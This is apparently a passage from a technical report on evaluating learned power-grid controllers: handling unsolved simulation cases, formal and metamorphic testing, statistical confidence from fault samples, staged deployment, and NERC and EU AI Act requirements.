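### Sorting the cases with an elastic solver

An elastic solver can now show what operation is still possible after each fault. *Fine-Tuning LLMs to Generate Economical and Reliable Actions for the Power Grid* (Chehade and Zhu, 2026) uses a DC version that minimises the cost of generation plus a fixed charge for each megawatt of load cut. It also chooses which lines to open, but with the lines fixed, it becomes a linear program that solves quickly and makes a good first pass. An AC elastic solver then has to confirm the result, because a case with no shedding in the DC model may still have a voltage problem.

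This leaves three groups of cases: those feasible at full demand, those feasible with shedding, and those for which the solver finds no AC answer. The unsolved group may be large. Coffrin and colleagues' full AC model, which allowed load shedding, failed on about a third of its badly damaged grids. A second solver or a different starting point may solve some of these cases. The rest should stay in the test under their own label.

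Suppose a tester runs a policy on 1,000 simulated faults. The simulation leaves 100 cases unsolved, and the policy succeeds in 855 of the other 900. Its success rate is 95% if the tester drops the unsolved cases, but over all 1,000 it could be anywhere from 85.5% to 95.5%. The tester should publish that range until a better simulation settles the unsolved cases.

Each case then needs four comparisons.

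| Rival | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| No action | Did the fault need a response at all? |
| Fixed scheme, such as staged shedding | Does learning add anything to a simple rule? |
| Strict solver | Is the policy faster or cheaper when full demand is feasible? |
| Elastic solver | Does the policy keep more load supplied when it is not? |

Every method should get the same measurements, permitted actions and deadline. If the elastic solver needs five seconds and a relay trips after two, the simulation should let the relay trip. The same applies to a policy that needs a slow repair step.

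### Simulating the aftermath

A steady-state calculation is fast enough to run on the whole fault set. The serious cases then need a dynamic simulation, which follows voltage and frequency through the seconds after the fault. The simulation has to include relay thresholds, relay timers and generators that trip on high voltage, some of them earlier than the rules allow, as happened in Spain. Each control action has to take effect after a realistic delay and change the measurements that follow.

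The main result is the energy that customers did not receive, compared case by case with the elastic solver. The test should also report the mean over the worst 1% of cases, because an overall average can hide a few disasters. For example, a policy that delivers all the energy needed in 990 cases but falls 1,000 megawatt-hours (MWh) short in each of ten others has an average shortfall of 10 MWh overall and 1,000 MWh over the worst 1%.

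Time beyond limits also matters. With $\rho(t)$ as a line's flow divided by its rating, a simple measure is

$$\int\max(0,\rho(t)-1)\,dt.$$

If overload is multiplied by duration, a 10% overload lasting ten minutes and a 50% overload lasting two minutes both score one minute, so the tester should also record the peak overload. For relays, the test should count missed and wrong trips per event.

### What disappears with the unsolved cases

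In Shamseldein's tests, the power flow diverged in 19 of 20 line trips but in none of 20 generator trips. Shamseldein concludes from the remaining cases that the safety checks provide reliable fallback under generator outages. That conclusion rests on 20 generator trips. Line trips remain almost untested, because only one converged, and one success in one trial is consistent with a failure rate as high as 95%. If the solver caused the divergence, the sensible next step is to use another one.

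Tests can also exclude faults because a rival method fails on them. Zeng, Molzahn and colleagues (2021), in *A Reinforcement Learning Approach to Parameter Selection for Distributed Optimal Power Flow*, trained a policy to tune a solver that splits the grid into small problems and solves them repeatedly until their answers agree. Under line outages absent from training, the policy cut the number of repetitions by 29% to 47%. According to a footnote, the researchers left out line outages for which the older tuning method led to infeasible solutions. Testing the policy on those outages could have shown whether it succeeds where the older method fails. Leaving them out is understandable in a comparison of speed, since a failed run has no finishing time, but the paper does not report how many there were.

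Chehade and Zhu fine-tuned a language model to choose which extra lines to open after a utility has shut lines down to prevent wildfires. On a 118-bus grid, the AC power flow failed for half of the original model's plans but for fewer than 10% of the fine-tuned models' plans. They compared voltages only in scenarios where the two fine-tuned models and an ordinary neural network all converged. The version trained on voltage preferences had the lowest median penalty.

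However, the ordinary network failed least often. The voltage comparison excluded any scenario that it solved and a language model did not, so its extra successes did not count. The effect is probably small because few scenarios failed, and Chehade and Zhu report the failure rates separately. With a failure rate of 30% or 40%, the same procedure could easily rank the wrong method first.

A power flow calculation can fail even when the grid would not black out, so counting every failure as a total loss would overstate the losses. Dynamic simulation can settle many of these cases, because it steps forward from the state before the fault and does not need a final equilibrium to exist. If the simulation fails too, the case stays unresolved and widens the published range.

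### Verifying a network for every input in a range

Even a large fault set is only a sample. Formal verification instead searches for the worst violation over every input in a stated range. Most of the networks in question are built from the operation $y=\max(0,x)$. If $x$ always lies between a negative number $l$ and a positive number $u$, a solver can represent that operation exactly as

$$y\ge0,\quad y\ge x,\quad y\le uz,\quad y\le x-l(1-z),\quad z\in\{0,1\}.$$

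When $z=0$ these conditions force $y$ to zero, and when $z=1$ they force $y$ to equal $x$. The solver combines the conditions for the whole network with the grid's equations and maximises the violation.

In the second invented city, two of the 40 MW lines are out, the 20 MW generator is running, and demand $d$ is between 60 and 100 MW, so the city needs to shed $d-60$. If the network sheds only $0.9(d-60)$, the overload is $0.1(d-60)$, and verification proves that it never exceeds 4 MW.

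Each unit that can switch between zero and a positive value can double the number of combinations to search. When the search takes too long, verification programs use simpler limits that are valid but can be very loose. In the city, a program that bounded demand and shedding separately would pair the highest demand with the lowest shedding and report a possible overload of 40 MW, ten times the true worst case.

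Giraud and colleagues verified dispatch networks for grids of up to 793 buses, enough for a regional grid, but their proofs don't cover outages. Every outage changes the grid's equations, so a straightforward extension to N-2 would need a separate proof for each pair of outages. The proofs also cover only a single dispatch, whereas a cascade involves a sequence of actions and relay trips. For now, verification is better suited to small, critical parts of a controller than to a complete N-k test.

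### Metamorphic tests

A tester can also find errors without knowing the right answer. Metamorphic testing changes the input in a way that should leave the answer the same, then compares the two outputs. For example, renumbering the buses in a data file does not change the grid, and neither does recording a 20 MW generator as two 10 MW generators.

Peng and Nair (2026), in *Metamorphic testing of learned AC optimal power flow surrogates reveals representation dependence*, defined thirteen changes of this kind. For each one they check whether

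$$P_r\,f(T_rd)=f(d),$$

where $f$ is the model, $d$ the original input, $T_r$ the change, and $P_r$ a step that matches the outputs to the original equipment. They used a conventional solver on a sample of cases to confirm that the changes really left the problem the same.

All 17 model and pipeline configurations tested failed at least six of the thirteen tests. With a tolerance a thousand times looser, each still failed at least four. Only two, GridSFM and LUMINA, were trained models. The other 15 had random weights, so their results can show that a design doesn't guarantee consistency, but not how a trained version would behave.

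Reordering the rows of GridSFM's input changed the cost of its proposed generation by a median of 23.4% of the solver's cost. Adding an unconnected grid to the file changed it by 50.2%. Peng and Nair traced the inconsistency to the way GridSFM's software prepares the inputs. The problems included an indexing bug and a step that turns numerical noise in a near-zero flow into a definite direction.

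All 17 configurations failed when the reference point for voltage angles moved. This could matter a great deal after multiple outages, which can split a grid into islands and make the software set a new reference point. A model might then change its dispatch for reasons unrelated to the damage.

AC-OPF can have several valid solutions, so two different answers do not prove that either is wrong. A model can also be consistent without being right. For example, a policy that never shed any load would pass every shedding comparison. Training on altered inputs reduced the error on such inputs in three of four models, but every prediction still broke the AC equations or limits. Consistency tests are still useful because they require few resources and can catch software errors that a larger fault set would miss.

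### How many cases are enough?

Suppose a controller passes 3,000 independent cases without a failure. If its true failure rate is $p$, the chance of this result is $(1-p)^{3000}$. Setting that chance to 5% gives

$$p=1-0.05^{1/3000}\approx0.001.$$

The failure rate is therefore below about 0.1% with 95% confidence. One failure in 3,000 would raise the limit to about 0.16%.

Whether a 0.1% failure rate is good enough depends on how often the controller acts. A controller that responds to one severe fault a year would fail about once in a thousand years. A dispatch model that runs every five minutes would fail about 105 times a year.

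The limit applies only to the distribution that the tester sampled. If just 30 of the 3,000 cases are multiple outages, passing all 30 shows only that the failure rate under multiple outages is below about 9.5%. A tester needs 3,000 multiple-outage cases to establish the same limit for them, and another 3,000 storm cases if storms are a separate concern.

The cases also have to be independent. If the tester makes 30 slight variations of each of 100 outages, the results within each group may be nearly identical. In the worst case, the test has only 100 independent trials, and the limit is about 3%. Peng and Nair therefore recommend counting only the original scenarios and keeping failed and infeasible cases on record.

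Cases chosen for their severity are good for finding weaknesses, but developers cannot use them to estimate the failure rate in ordinary service without correcting for how the cases were chosen. Developers also have to restart the test count after every repair. If they retrain the policy on the faults it failed, passing those faults later proves little, so they need to test it on new ones.

### From the laboratory to the control room

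In a hardware-in-the-loop trial, engineers connect the real relay or control computer to a simulator that runs in real time. The device receives signals through its normal inputs, and its commands change the simulated grid. The trial can reveal slow communications, noisy sensors and lost messages, and engineers can repeat faults that nobody would risk on a live network. The trial will still miss a wrong relay setting if the simulator has the correct one.

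The next step is shadow operation, in which the controller receives live data and records what it would do but cannot act. This is a good way to find bad data feeds and absurd proposals on ordinary days, but it produces very little evidence about rare faults. If the grid has ten severe events in a year and the controller appears to handle them all, its failure rate could still be as high as 26%. Engineers also have to simulate what would have happened next, because nobody carried out the proposals.

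The developer can then give the controller more authority in stages. Shamseldein proposes a scale from level 0, where people set everything by hand, to level 5, where the system runs alone under all conditions. At level 2, software proposes settings and a person approves them. Shamseldein places the learned frequency controller at level 4, autonomous within its design conditions, although it was trained on synthetic data and tested only in simulation.

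Operators have minutes to approve a dispatch decision, but relays and fast load shedding must act too quickly for human approval. For those, it makes more sense to limit the type and size of action. A controller could first adjust a battery within a narrow range, then redispatch generators, and disconnect customers only after long experience with the milder actions. It should advance to each stage based on its results, and a set condition should automatically return it to the earlier stage.

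There is little evidence about these failures from real control rooms. Shamseldein describes the use of deep reinforcement learning there as virtually non-existent. Wilden (2026), in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI*, reports that utilities use AI to forecast demand and to decide which equipment to maintain first, and that uneven or unauditable outputs are holding back wider use. One expert told Wilden that most utilities could not work out afterwards what an AI system had read or done, or why. Such a utility would learn little from shadow operation, so it needs complete logs first.

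### What the rules require

NERC's planning standard requires planners to test the grid against certain multiple outages, but it doesn't require a separate test of a learned controller. NERC's standard for remedial action schemes, PRC-012-2, comes closer to requiring one. The owner must submit a new or functionally modified scheme to the regional reliability coordinator for review before it enters service, and must test it periodically afterwards. A learned load-shedding controller could fall under this standard, and retraining would probably count as a modification. However, the standard suits schemes with preset logic, which reviewers can read line by line.

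Another NERC standard, CIP-010, requires utilities to keep a baseline record of the software on important control systems and manage changes to it. *AI Change Management for Utilities*, by the security consultancy Ampyx Cyber, warns that a vendor can update a model and change how an AI tool behaves without altering that baseline. The utility's change process may therefore not detect the update. Any failure rate from earlier tests would no longer apply, so a utility should lock the model version in its contract and repeat the tests after each update.

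The European Union's AI Act lists AI used as a safety component in electricity supply as high-risk. Developers of such systems will have to manage risks, control the quality of their data and provide for human oversight, but these duties do not apply yet. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, reports that Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 postponed them by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, without changing their content. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, the Act is expected to take full effect in 2028. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the amendments were mostly cosmetic and only bought time.

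It is also unclear which grid controllers the Act covers. The 2024 text describes safety components as systems that directly protect infrastructure or people but are not necessary for the infrastructure to function. A learned relay or load-shedding controller plausibly meets the first criterion, but a dispatch model that mainly saves money may not, even though a bad dispatch can overload lines.

The Act requires an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness but sets no numerical threshold. Neither the Act nor these NERC standards specify which combinations of faults a learned controller must withstand, what to do with unsolved test cases, or whether the developer must compare the controller with an elastic solver.

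Energy regulators may provide more specific guidance. Ofgem, the British regulator, is consulting on good-practice guidance in *Approach to AI assurance in the energy sector*. Walton (2026) reports in *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in ‘growing dependency’* that New York's regulators are auditing how utilities use AI because they see new risks to critical infrastructure.
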